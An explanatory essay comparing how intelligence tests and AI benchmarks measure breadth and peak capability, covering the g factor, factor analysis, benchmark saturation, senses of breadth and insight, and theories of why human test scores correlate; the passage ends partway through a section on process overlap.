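# Breadth versus peak capability in measuring intelligence, human and machine

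## What intelligence tests and AI benchmarks measure

Psychologists use intelligence tests to infer how able a person is from their performance on a set of tasks, and developers use AI benchmarks to do the same for computer systems. The result is usually a number, which may not show whether the person or system does many kinds of task tolerably well or does one thing that hardly anyone else can do. How closely breadth and peak capability are related is an old question about people and a newer one about machines, and any answer depends on how the scores were obtained.

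### Batteries, standard scores and correlations

Psychologists usually measure intelligence with a battery of short, varied tests rather than a single task. These include tests such as defining words, repeating digits backwards, copying a pattern with blocks, or matching symbols under a time limit. The current Wechsler battery for adults, the WAIS-5, has 20 subtests according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 by the numbers*, and the ten primary ones take about an hour.

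Raw scores from such different tests cannot be compared directly, because thirty symbols matched and fourteen words defined have no common unit. Test publishers therefore first give the battery to a norm sample, a large group chosen to resemble the population. Pearson collected the WAIS-5 norms in 2023 and 2024 from a sample matched to the census on five demographic variables. A standard score shows where a person stands relative to the norm sample. On the usual scale, the average is 100 and one standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically fall from the average, is 15 points. A score of 115 is one standard deviation above the average and higher than the scores of about 84% of people.

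A sample *WISC-V Score Report*, for the Wechsler battery for children, shows a child with a full-scale IQ of 97, at the 42nd percentile. The child scored 111 in visual-spatial ability, higher than 77% of the norm group, but 82 in working memory (the small store of information people keep active while they work on it), higher than only 12%. The full-scale IQ fairly summarizes the child's overall performance but doesn't describe either of these abilities well.

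Standard scores measure performance only relative to a norm group. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) notes that performance on intelligence tests rose across the middle half of the twentieth century. A score of 100 therefore represents a different performance on one generation's norms than on the next's.

The other basic tool is the correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores are related. A statistician computes it by expressing every score in standard deviations from the mean, multiplying each person's two scores together, and averaging the products. The result is between −1 and 1. If two tests correlate at 0.56, people who score one standard deviation above the mean on the first (115 on the IQ scale) will score, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above the mean on the second (about 108). The square of a correlation is the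 share of the variation in one test that the other accounts for, here about 31%.

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman used correlations to study schoolchildren's abilities. His best-known table covers boys at a preparatory school, all taking music lessons, and relates their standing in classics, French, English and mathematics to their musical talent and their ability to tell which of two tones was higher. Every correlation was positive, from 0.40 to 0.83. Oddly, musical talent correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with telling tones apart (0.40). Spearman concluded that dissimilar activities correlate because all are "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function".

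The sample was small and the measures were rough, but the basic finding has held up. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. Deary and colleagues recount that the American psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found the pattern in every one, including those by researchers who had claimed to find no general factor.

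### Extracting a factor

Factor analysis condenses a table of correlations into a few underlying dimensions. Suppose, for example, that tests A and B correlate at 0.56, A and C at 0.48, and B and C at 0.42. Suppose also that each test score is the sum of a common factor, multiplied by a weight specific to that test, and a remainder unrelated to the factor or the other tests. The weights, written *a*, *b* and *c*, are called factor loadings. In this simple case, each loading is also the correlation between its test and the factor.

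Since the factor is all that any two tests share, the correlation between them must equal the product of their loadings:

- *a* × *b* = 0.56
- *a* × *c* = 0.48
- *b* × *c* = 0.42

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives *a*² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64, so *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7 and *c* = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. The squared loadings are 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, which average just under 0.50. The factor therefore accounts for about half the variance of the three tests, and specific skill and measurement error account for the rest.

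The remainder is substantial. Someone one standard deviation above average on the factor should score about 109 on test C, but scores among people at that level will still vary with a standard deviation of 12 points.

Three tests give three correlations from which to calculate three loadings. A solution nearly always exists, so finding one is no evidence for a single factor. Four tests give six correlations for four loadings, so the correlations can be inconsistent with a single factor. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. If one factor is enough, multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other should give the same product for every split. For the four school subjects in Spearman's table, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close but not equal.

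The general factor, or *g*, best summarises the shared correlations across a whole battery. Carroll's re-analysis put its share at around 40% of people's differences in performance, sometimes more; *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a typical range of 40 to 60%. Such percentages depend partly on the method used. Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the single dimension that captures the most variance of any kind, including some that the tests don't share. For the three tests above, it would give about 66%, where factor analysis gives 50%.

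McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical factor, from theoretical *g*, a still unidentified brain mechanism that would produce it. Psychologists agree on psychometric *g* but have rival explanations of the manifold, some of which involve no general ability.

### General, broad and narrow abilities

One factor seldom explains everything that tests have in common, because similar tests share something extra. Spearman himself found this when he compared two Latin subjects with two French ones. What the Latin pair had in common overlapped only 74% with what the French pair had in common.

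Later researchers built these extras into a hierarchy. Its most widely used form is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and Carroll. The general factor sits at the top and narrow abilities, such as memory for associated pairs or knowledge of words, at the bottom. Between them lie the broad abilities. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* puts the narrow abilities at more than 80 and the broad ones at about eight:

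| Broad ability | A typical task |
|---|---|
| Comprehension-knowledge | Defining words, answering general-knowledge questions |
| Fluid reasoning | Finding the rule behind a series of abstract patterns |
| Working memory | Repeating a string of digits backwards |
| Learning efficiency | Learning the names that go with unfamiliar pictures |
| Retrieval fluency | Naming as many animals as possible in a minute |
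| Visual processing | Picking out the same shape after rotation |
| Auditory processing | Telling similar speech sounds apart |
| Processing speed | Crossing out matching symbols against the clock |

The list is not fully settled, and *Giftedness* describes an updated version with 16 broad abilities. The three men also disagreed about whether a general factor belongs at the top. Carroll accepted one, though he conceded it might be a mathematical artefact, while Horn rejected it outright. McGrew, who worked with both Carroll and Horn, explains that the joint name dates from 1999, when the test author Richard Woodcock negotiated it as a convenient umbrella term. Carroll and Horn both came to dislike the name because it implied a union that never took place.

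McGrew's own analysis of 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 shows how the levels combine. Every test loaded positively on the general factor, *g*, but the loadings ranged from 0.25 to 0.86, so some tests reflect it strongly and others only weakly.

The two broad abilities that matter most for what follows are fluid reasoning and crystallised ability, which Cattell distinguished. Fluid reasoning is solving new problems that stored knowledge does not answer, while crystallised ability is using knowledge and skill acquired from education and experience. Some of the best evidence for the distinction comes from ageing. Vocabulary and general knowledge hold fairly steady from young adulthood into old age, as Deary and colleagues report, whereas average performance on abstract reasoning, speed and memory declines. A single task can draw on both abilities. *Education and Cognitive Functioning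 Across the Life Span* gives the example of naming as many words as possible from one category, which requires knowing many words and being able to search through them quickly.

### A property of populations

*g* can account for 40% of the differences between people without being a quantity in each person's head that some people have more of. If everyone in a population had the same excellent abilities, scores would differ only through measurement error, no test would correlate with any other, and factor analysis would find no *g*, even though everyone was highly intelligent. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) makes the broader point that the *g* factor is a feature of the population sample and does not measure how general any one member of it is.

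When building intelligence tests, psychologists drop items that everyone or no one solves, because these don't distinguish between people. An ability that all adults share therefore doesn't show up in *g*, however much they depend on it.

A psychologist can still work out a *g* score for one person. The score estimates where that person stands among others, which is useful for prediction, but it does not show how the person's abilities relate to one another. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 young adults work on nine tasks of speed, memory and working memory on about 100 days each. They could then test whether people who do well on one task do well on the others, and whether a person's good days on one task are also good days on the others.

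The nine tasks were related differently across people than within individuals. The researchers measured how evenly the tasks contributed to the largest shared dimension, on a scale with a maximum of 3. The figure was 2.93 across people, but within people it averaged 1.06 after the researchers removed gradual improvement with practice. For almost all of the tasks, the correlations between people predicted one person's daily fluctuations no better than guessing that person's own average. Daily fluctuation is only one way to study how a single mind works, and perhaps not the best one. Still, nobody would have guessed the correlations within individuals from the correlations between people.

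### Benchmarks as a battery

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of academic subjects, and its metric is the percentage a model gets right. Developers usually report scores on a dozen or more benchmarks when they release a model, and together these closely resemble a test battery. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats them as one, putting models in the rows of the table, where psychologists put people, and benchmarks in the columns. The same mathematics then applies, and researchers have used it to look for a general factor in language models.

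As with intelligence tests, a benchmark's name doesn't guarantee what it measures. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. A "reasoning" benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark ranked the models about as similarly as two benchmarks with the same label did. The rankings on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other measures of bias, because a model can get BBQ's questions wrong through either prejudice or poor reasoning. For example, one question describes Maria and John as often going to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the right answer is that nobody can tell.

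None of this proves that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a machine. Desai and colleagues did not control for overall model quality, which could raise both. The comparison with people is shaky here because there is no natural population of AI systems to sample. The models in such a table are successive products, most of them better than the last at nearly everything, and that alone will make scores rise together.

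AI developers know the benchmarks and, as Krakauer notes, optimise their models against them, which creates a feedback loop that ordinary psychological testing lacks. A developer can add training material that resembles the questions, or choose between versions of a model by their scores. The resulting gains may be real on the tested tasks, but the scores become weaker evidence of ability on other tasks, which the test was meant to assess.

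Extensive practice has a similar effect on people, whose scores on the practised tasks become less correlated with their scores on other tests. Before a hundred days of training, the working-memory scores of Schmiedek's participants correlated at between 0.82 and 0.96 with reasoning on a separate paper-and-pencil test, depending on how fast the tasks ran. Afterwards the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.68. For perceptual speed, the correlation with the matching paper test fell from 0.58 to 0.28. People rarely train this much for a test, but AI developers have strong commercial reasons to train their systems this way.

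### Saturation

Benchmarks also become saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define saturation as the loss of reliable power to tell the top models apart, with scores close to the benchmark's ceiling. (Spearman used "saturated" differently, for roughly what psychologists now call a loading.) If the leading models bunch together well below the ceiling, the paper's term is stagnation, because a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

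Their index of saturation compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the gap's standard error, which is how much the gap might vary by chance. The index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap divided by its standard error. It approaches 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and 0 when the gap is relatively large. The index uses the square root of the number of questions as the effective size of the test, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the others. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions, if the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%, the index is about 0.78, which counts as high. If the fifth-best model had scored 80%, the index would be close to zero.

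Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had a saturation index of 0.7 or more. These probably include some on which scores have merely stalled, because the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, whatever its level. Age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors, with older and smaller benchmarks tending to be more saturated. The researchers suspect that repeated optimisation against a fixed target is the cause, though their data cannot establish this. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but the evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

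By mid-2026, several leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, and developers had moved to harder tests such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) records that neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was released with a score on MMLU or the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Developers may also omit scores for other reasons, such as cost or marketing.

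When every model scores about the same on a benchmark, there is no variation left to correlate, so the benchmark drops out of any factor analysis, as does an item that everyone solves on a human test. Publishers of human tests can revise a battery slowly because the population changes slowly. Krakauer points out that AI benchmarks are introduced and abandoned within months, so the battery changes along with the models. In his table of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, only 42% of the cells contain a score. Early models were never tested on the later benchmarks, many of which did not yet exist, and few developers run later models on the early ones.

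## What breadth and peak capability mean

"Broad" could describe a model that handles many kinds of task, one that takes account of many things at once, or one that does about equally well at everything. Without a settled definition, even a complete table of scores for every model on every benchmark would not show which model is broadest. "Peak capability" is also ambiguous, because it could mean solving a very hard problem or having an idea that nobody has had before.

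### Three senses of breadth

Coverage is the number of kinds of task that a person or system can do to a stated standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe a similar idea in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, where they call an intelligence more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. A system gains coverage when it learns a new kind of task without losing an old one.

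Raising the standard from writing a clear letter to writing a good novel shrinks nearly everyone's coverage. Coverage also depends on how tasks are counted. Arithmetic could be one kind of task or four, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any list of goals and environments involves arbitrary choices. If one system can do everything another can and more, it has greater coverage on any list. But when each can do something the other can't, as with a chess program and a self-driving car, which one covers more depends on the list. People usually write the list, and they tend to leave off things that people can't do, such as sensing electric fields in water.

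Simultaneous capacity is the number of variables that a mind can hold and relate in one step of thought. Counting a task's inputs can badly overstate the capacity it needs. A lender's formula might use a thousand facts about an applicant, but if it only multiplies each by a weight and adds the results, a clerk could work through it one fact at a time, remembering only a running total. A task needs more capacity when its variables interact. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure only in older women. Neither age nor sex alone is enough to predict its effect, so a doctor has to consider drug, age and sex together. A mind with more simultaneous capacity can handle interactions among more variables without breaking them into smaller steps.

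The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a well-known claim of this sort in 2005. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote him as saying that narrow AI, meaning software that performs one specific function, could "manage and consider thousands of variables simultaneously". Computers could certainly take in thousands of inputs by then, but it is unclear from "manage and consider" whether they related thousands of variables in a single step. Kurzweil was describing systems with very little coverage, so he evidently thought a machine could consider a great deal at once and still do only one job.

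Evenness is how similar performance is across abilities. The scores of the child in the sample WISC-V report would become more even if the high visual-spatial score fell or the low working-memory score rose. Evenness doesn't measure how good the performance is, so someone who does equally badly on every test has a perfectly even profile.

It also requires a common scale. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a score of 0.75 on one task is almost never equivalent to 0.75 on another. Standard scores avoid this problem, but they make the average person's profile flat by construction. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) has two diagrams that each show 20 domains as the spokes of a wheel, with human performance as a circle. A "savant" program extends beyond the circle on two spokes, and a superintelligence does so on all but three. The human profile is round only because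 human performance is the unit on every spoke, and it would be jagged on a scale based on what is easy for computers.

### Hard problems and new ideas

The simpler kind of peak is the hardest problem that a person or system can solve. Comparing peaks requires a measure of difficulty, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two kinds. One is based on properties of the problem, such as its number of components or the memory it requires, and the other on how many people or systems solve it. The two can rank problems differently, especially when machines are involved. Almost no one can multiply two 20-digit numbers in their head, but a simple device can. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* therefore counts both a pocket calculator and a protein-folding predictor as savants, though they differ enormously in complexity.

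A peak is also a maximum, so it rises with the number of attempts. Someone who guesses at enough multiple-choice questions will eventually get a very hard one right. A fair comparison has to fix the number of attempts or require a set success rate, for example by reporting the highest difficulty at which a system succeeds half the time.

The other kind of peak is original insight, which means solving a problem by finding a new way to represent it rather than by working through known steps. *The Legend of John von Neumann* (Halmos, 1973) retells a puzzle that shows the difference. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour. A fly starts at one front wheel and flies back and forth between the two front wheels at 15 miles an hour until the bicycles meet. How far does it fly?

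The slow method is to add up the legs of the journey. The fly and the oncoming bicycle approach each other at 25 miles an hour, so they meet after 20/25 = 0.8 hours, when the fly has covered 12 miles. By then the bicycles are 4 miles apart, a fifth of the original distance, so each leg is a fifth as long as the one before. The total is 12 + 2.4 + 0.48 + … = 12 / (1 − 1/5) = 15 miles. The quick method is to multiply the fly's speed by its time in the air. The bicycles meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles.

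In the story, the mathematician John von Neumann answered instantly, and the disappointed questioner said he must have heard the trick before. Von Neumann replied that he had simply summed the series. He could have reached 15 by insight, by calculation or from memory, and the answer alone would not have shown which. Changing the problem can help tell these apart. If the cyclists kept speeding up and slowing down but still met after an hour, the series would be very hard to sum, while the quick method would still give 15 miles.

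An insight may be new only to the person who has it, as when a child works out the fly puzzle unaided. It is original if nobody has had it before, and greater the more problems the new representation opens up. In *Birds and Frogs* (2009), the physicist Freeman Dyson gives an example from 1926. Erwin Schrödinger had written an equation for a particle that looked like the equation for heat flow, and it made no sense. When he put the square root of minus one into it, it became a wave equation, which Dyson describes as the basis of all of chemistry and most of physics.

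Solving a very hard problem sometimes takes originality. Dyson notes that Andrew Wiles had to explore a new field of mathematical ideas to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. But Dyson also reports the mathematician Yuri Manin's view that people usually solve problems by applying old ideas in new ways, and that new ideas mostly come from broad research programmes. If Manin is right, a list of the hardest problems someone has solved may be a poor guide to their originality.

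### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides up the territory differently. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which combines wide coverage with high peaks. He then distinguishes three forms, which *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes:

- A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
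- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, uses the analogy of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

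None of these forms exactly matches a sense of breadth or peak. Speed lets a mind solve harder problems before a deadline, but with unlimited time a slower mind of the same kind would solve them too. A collective can increase its coverage by recruiting someone with a missing skill. It does best on tasks that divide into parts, so it may gain little on a step that requires one mind to relate many variables. Quality is the closest to peak capability, though Bostrom's definition doesn't distinguish solving harder problems from having newer ideas.

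### Three questions about separability

People who ask whether breadth and peak capability can be separated may be asking whether one is conceivable without the other, whether they correlate, or whether one causes or limits the other. These questions need different kinds of evidence.

A coherent description of a system with breadth but no peak capability, or the reverse, is enough to show that one is conceivable without the other. The definitions do rule out some combinations. A system that does every kind of task to a very high standard must have high peaks, so breadth without peaks is possible only at a modest standard.

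Whether breadth and peak capability correlate depends on the population. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren of all ages because older children have bigger feet and know more words. The correlation should largely vanish among children born in the same month. A table of successive AI models resembles the whole school, since newer models tend to have both greater breadth and higher peak capability.

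A correlation between breadth and peak capability can easily mislead about whether changing one would change the other. Suppose original thinking requires a certain minimum of working memory and gains nothing from any more. Among people above the minimum, memory and originality would be uncorrelated, even though nobody could be original without the memory. Limited resources could also create a trade-off between breadth and peak capability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that a species able to cope with two undemanding situations is more likely to thrive than one that can cope only with a third, more demanding situation, if all three are equally common and equally rewarding. Evolution would then favour breadth over peak capability.

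One capability can also lead to another indirectly. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom as saying that his three forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", because each is especially good at different tasks, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. For example, a very large team of ordinary engineers might never have a certain idea but still build a machine that does.

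### Four hard cases

The table applies the definitions to four cases, only the first of which certainly exists. "Open" means that the description leaves the matter undecided.

| Case | Coverage | Simultaneous capacity | Evenness | Hardest problem solved | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program | One game | Open | Very low | Beyond any person, in chess | Doubtful |
| A helper that does everything simple and nothing hard | Very wide, at a low standard | Open | High | Easy | None needed |
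| A mind that relates 500 variables but never reframes a problem | Open | Enormous | Open | Very hard, if someone else has framed it well | None |
| A thinker with one deep idea and ordinary memory | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary, with one exception | Possibly very hard | High, at least once |

The chess program is the clearest example of peak capability without breadth. Whether it has insight is harder to judge. A program may play a strong move that no grandmaster has considered, but if it found the move by searching through positions in the way its programmers specified, it has produced a new move without a new way of representing positions. A program that had learned its own representation would have a better claim to insight.

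Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ask whether a system like the helper could be general without being very intelligent. Such a system is easy to imagine but may be unstable, because many hard tasks are long chains of simple ones. A helper that gets each simple step right 99% of the time will complete a chain of 100 steps about 37% of the time, and a chain of 500 less than 1% of the time. At 99.99% reliability, it would complete the 500 steps about 95% of the time. The helper stays bad at hard tasks only if it makes mistakes, loses track, or can't tell which simple steps to take. Making it more reliable at simple tasks could therefore raise its peak without teaching it any new kind of task.

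The mind with 500 variables can consider 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million sets of three. If the solution depends on a quantity that isn't among the 500, none of those combinations will contain that quantity. Such a mind could also treat possible representations as further variables and search through them, but it would then be reframing problems. The disagreement is therefore over whether finding a representation is the same sort of operation as relating variables within one.

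An episode Dyson recounts suggests that capacity is not always the obstacle to connecting ideas. In 1943 he heard the mathematician Mary Cartwright lecture on the erratic behaviour of an equation for amplifiers. Seven years later he heard von Neumann explain how computers would make it possible to control the weather. That plan fails because the weather is often erratic in the same way. Dyson had only two ideas to connect, but it never occurred to him that they were related.

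The thinker with one idea could have been lucky. If a million people each try an unlikely approach, one of them may succeed without being unusually able, so a single success is better evidence of an achievement than of a capability. Having an ordinary memory is only a weak objection to calling the thinker capable. Paper can hold the results of earlier steps, so working memory limits the size of each step more than the length of the argument.

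### Von Neumann and Einstein

The physicist Eugene Wigner knew both von Neumann and Albert Einstein well, and his comparison of the two is a popular example of how one person can have more breadth and another more depth. Wigner wrote in *The Recollections of Eugene P. Wigner*, as told to Andrew Szanton, that he had never met a mind as "quick and acute" as von Neumann's, but that Einstein's understanding was deeper and his mind more original.

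Wigner had given a slightly different account years earlier, in the *Interview of Eugene Wigner by Thomas S. Kuhn* (1963), where he described von Neumann's brain as a marvel and an exception among scientists. He counted Einstein among the rest, who were bright but set apart mainly by their interest in science and their pleasure in inventing things. By this account, Einstein's advantage may have come as much from motivation as from ability.

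Even taken at face value, the comparison is not quite between breadth and peak capability, because quickness is neither, as Bostrom's speed superintelligence shows. Von Neumann did work across many fields. Halmos, once his assistant, counts more than 150 papers, about 60 in pure mathematics, 60 in applied mathematics and 20 in physics. But Halmos also recalls gaps in his knowledge, especially in number theory and algebraic topology. Von Neumann once failed to recognise a standard diagram of a torus, the surface of a ring, that most graduate students knew.

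"Deep" is no more precise. Wigner describes Einstein's understanding as deeper than von Neumann's. Dyson divides mathematicians into birds, who see farther, and frogs, who see deeper, and he calls Einstein a bird and von Neumann a frog. Wigner seems to mean getting closer to fundamental principles, while Dyson means mastering the details of a particular problem.

The stories are also unreliable. Halmos warns that many are "undocumented and unverifiable". In The Intrinsic Perspective's *John von Neumann Shot Lightning From His Arse*, Erik Hoel examines a famous one. Von Neumann's colleague Herman Goldstine asked him how *A Tale of Two Cities* began, and von Neumann recited the opening until Goldstine stopped him. Goldstine took this as evidence of perfect recall, but according to a biography Hoel cites, von Neumann had memorised those pages years before to improve his English.

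Even if the anecdote is accurate, it shows only that a person need not be equally exceptional in quickness and originality. Two people are too few to establish a correlation, and these two were far from a random sample. Suppose that quickness and originality are unrelated in the population, and that physicists enter Wigner's circle by being exceptional in either. Anyone in the circle who isn't exceptionally original must then be exceptionally quick, and vice versa. The two traits would seem negatively correlated to someone who knew only members of that circle.

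## Why human test scores rise together, and how uneven people still are

Mental abilities are positively correlated across ordinary people, though quickness and originality may have seemed opposed in Wigner's circle of physicists. Arithmetic accounts for part of this, because if two tests rank people in opposite orders, a third can't reverse both rankings. Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, points out that the average correlation among *n* tests therefore cannot fall below −1/(*n* − 1), which is −0.11 for ten tests. But the average could still be zero, so psychologists have to explain why the correlations are positive. Their four main explanations all fit the correlations fairly well but differ in what else they predict.

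### One common cause

Spearman thought that people differ in a kind of mental energy that every task draws on. Later psychologists have instead proposed mental speed, nerve-cell efficiency or working memory capacity, but the logic is the same. People with more of the common cause do better on every test, and the tests that depend on it most have the highest loadings. Among people with the same amount of it, tests as different as vocabulary and mental rotation should be uncorrelated. Anything that increases it should improve performance on every test.

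Researchers have searched for this common cause but haven't agreed on one. In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) call the condition of the brain's white matter, its long-distance wiring, a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10% of the variance in *g*. They also report that very simple mental tasks never correlate with IQ above about 0.30 and do not correlate with one another, which they take as evidence that *g* has several independent sources. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two tasks that each correlate at 0.30 with *g* should correlate at only 0.09 with each other, even if *g* is a single thing.

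### Thomson's bonds

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed that the correlations do not require a common cause. He imagined the mind as a large pool of "bonds", which were very simple causes of performance, some inherited and some learned. Each test calls on a random sample of them.

Suppose the pool contains 10,000 bonds, people differ on each one independently and to the same extent, and a test score is the sum of the bonds the test uses. One test uses a fraction *p* = 0.25 of the pool and another uses *q* = 0.36.

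- The tests use 2,500 and 3,600 bonds.
- About 36% of the first test's 2,500 bonds will also belong to the second test, so the two share about 900.
- Only the shared bonds make the scores vary together, so the covariance is proportional to 900.
- The variances are proportional to 2,500 and 3,600, and the standard deviations to 50 and 60.
- The expected correlation is 900 / (50 × 60) = 0.3.

In general, the correlation is *pqN* / √(*pN* × *qN*) = √(*pq*), and the pool size, *N*, cancels out. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, even though nobody has a general capacity and a person's level on one bond is unrelated to their level on any other.

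A factor analyst with enough tests of this kind would still find a general factor. The two tests would have loadings of √0.25 = 0.5 and √0.36 = 0.6, whose product is also 0.3. Spearman's check on four tests would not reveal the mistake, because its three products of correlations are equal on average. Thomson made this point in 1916 with artificial correlations that had Spearman's pattern but no general factor behind them. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) accepts that correlations cannot distinguish the two models, and suggests looking for geometric constraints on people's expected scores instead.

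Thomson thought that a table of correlations with one dominant factor showed that the mind has hardly any structure, since any bonds can combine for any task. Spearman's followers thought such a table revealed the mind's structure, but Thomson took departures from a single factor as the evidence of structure. He noted that more factors are usually needed to explain adults' scores than children's, probably because education and work have organised adults' minds.

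*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) argues that Thomson merely cut *g* into pieces, because a bond that can help with any test is already a small general ability, and the fractions *p* and *q* are squared *g* loadings under another name. Tredoux is right that chance alone cannot produce the positive manifold, because the bonds must mostly help on the tests that use them. Thomson himself reported that if bonds could help or hinder to any degree, the correlations would vanish in a very large pool. But it matters whether *g* is in pieces, because if it is, there may be no single thing for neuroscientists to find or teachers to improve, and two people with equal scores may have quite different bonds.

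Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, summarise three objections to Thomson's theory from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high *g* loadings, though they ought to use few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to have nearly everything in common, yet they correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest. High correlations are also hard to explain, since two equally demanding tests that correlate at 0.75 must each use three-quarters of the pool. Thomson replied that similar tests may sample the same small region of the mind. That is plausible, but a theorist free to choose the regions can fit almost any set of correlations.

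### Mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues start from growth instead of overlap. A child with a better memory can develop better strategies, which in turn make better use of memory. Vocabulary and reasoning may help each other in the same way. The researchers adapted a model of ecosystems in which species benefit one another:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ Σ*M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the level of one ability, *a*ᵢ is how fast it grows, *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps it. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ*M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so each ability ends up above *K*ᵢ by an amount that depends on all the others.

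In one simulation, the researchers gave 1,000 artificial people 16 abilities each, with limits that were unrelated to one another, and set every *M*ᵢⱼ to 0.05. With these values, each ability's final level is (*K*ᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05. Every ability includes the same sum, so the abilities should correlate at about 0.51. The simulated correlations were close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. Without mutual help, the correlations were close to zero. When the researchers instead removed the mutual help and correlated the limits themselves, as a common cause would, the results looked almost the same as under mutualism.

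The sum of the limits acts like *g* in this model, but one person's total may be high because of memory and another's because of language. Varying the strength of the links also reproduces the hierarchy of abilities. The researchers divided the 16 abilities into four clusters and set the links to 0.08 within clusters and 0.02 between them. This produced four broad factors with a general factor above them.

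Mutualism predicts that a gain in one ability should later lead to gains in others. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Better initial scores in either vocabulary or reasoning went with larger gains in the other. Mutualism fitted the changes better than either a common cause or Cattell's idea that people invest fluid ability in acquiring knowledge. However, something the study did not measure, such as better schooling, could have driven both gains. Another study, of 160 Chinese primary-school children, found similar mutual effects between fluid intelligence and the ability to learn associations, but *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* disputes that result using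 simulated data.

The mutualism model also predicts that early scores should be poor guides to later ones, because the abilities have had little time to interact. In 1949, Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between performance in the first three years of life and at 18. However, the psychologist Gilles Gignac argues that *g* is already stable from about the age of three, when mutualism predicts weaker correlations. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues dispute his reasoning in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017).

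### Process overlap

Kovacs and Conway also propose overlapping processes, but in their theory the overlap isn't random. Some processes are specific to verbal or spatial tasks. Others are executive, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, and a wide variety of tests require them. No single process is involved in every test, so there is still no general ability, but executive processes overlap with the specific ones often enough to make all the tests correlate.

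They also specify that strength in one process can make up for weakness in another only within the same domain. When a problem draws on several domains, a person has to pass the part that belongs to each, so the chance of solving it is the product of the chances of passing its parts. Suppose two people have a 90% and a 60% chance of passing the verbal part of a question. If both have a 40% chance of passing its executive part, they will solve it 36% and 24% of the time, a gap of 12 points. If both have a 95% chance on the executive part, the figures are 85.5% and 57%, a gap of 28.5 points. Weak executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck that hides differences in verbal ability.

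Experiments on "goal neglect" by the neuroscientist John Duncan make the bottleneck more plausible. Participants read letters aloud from one of two streams on a screen until a symbol indicated which stream to watch next. Some never switched, though they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. Neglect was almost universal among people with fluid-reasoning scores below 85 and almost absent among those above 100. The theory also predicts that people's worst performance should correlate more strongly with *g* than their best. In one study Kovacs and Conway cite, people's slowest reaction times correlated nearly twice as strongly with *g* as their fastest.

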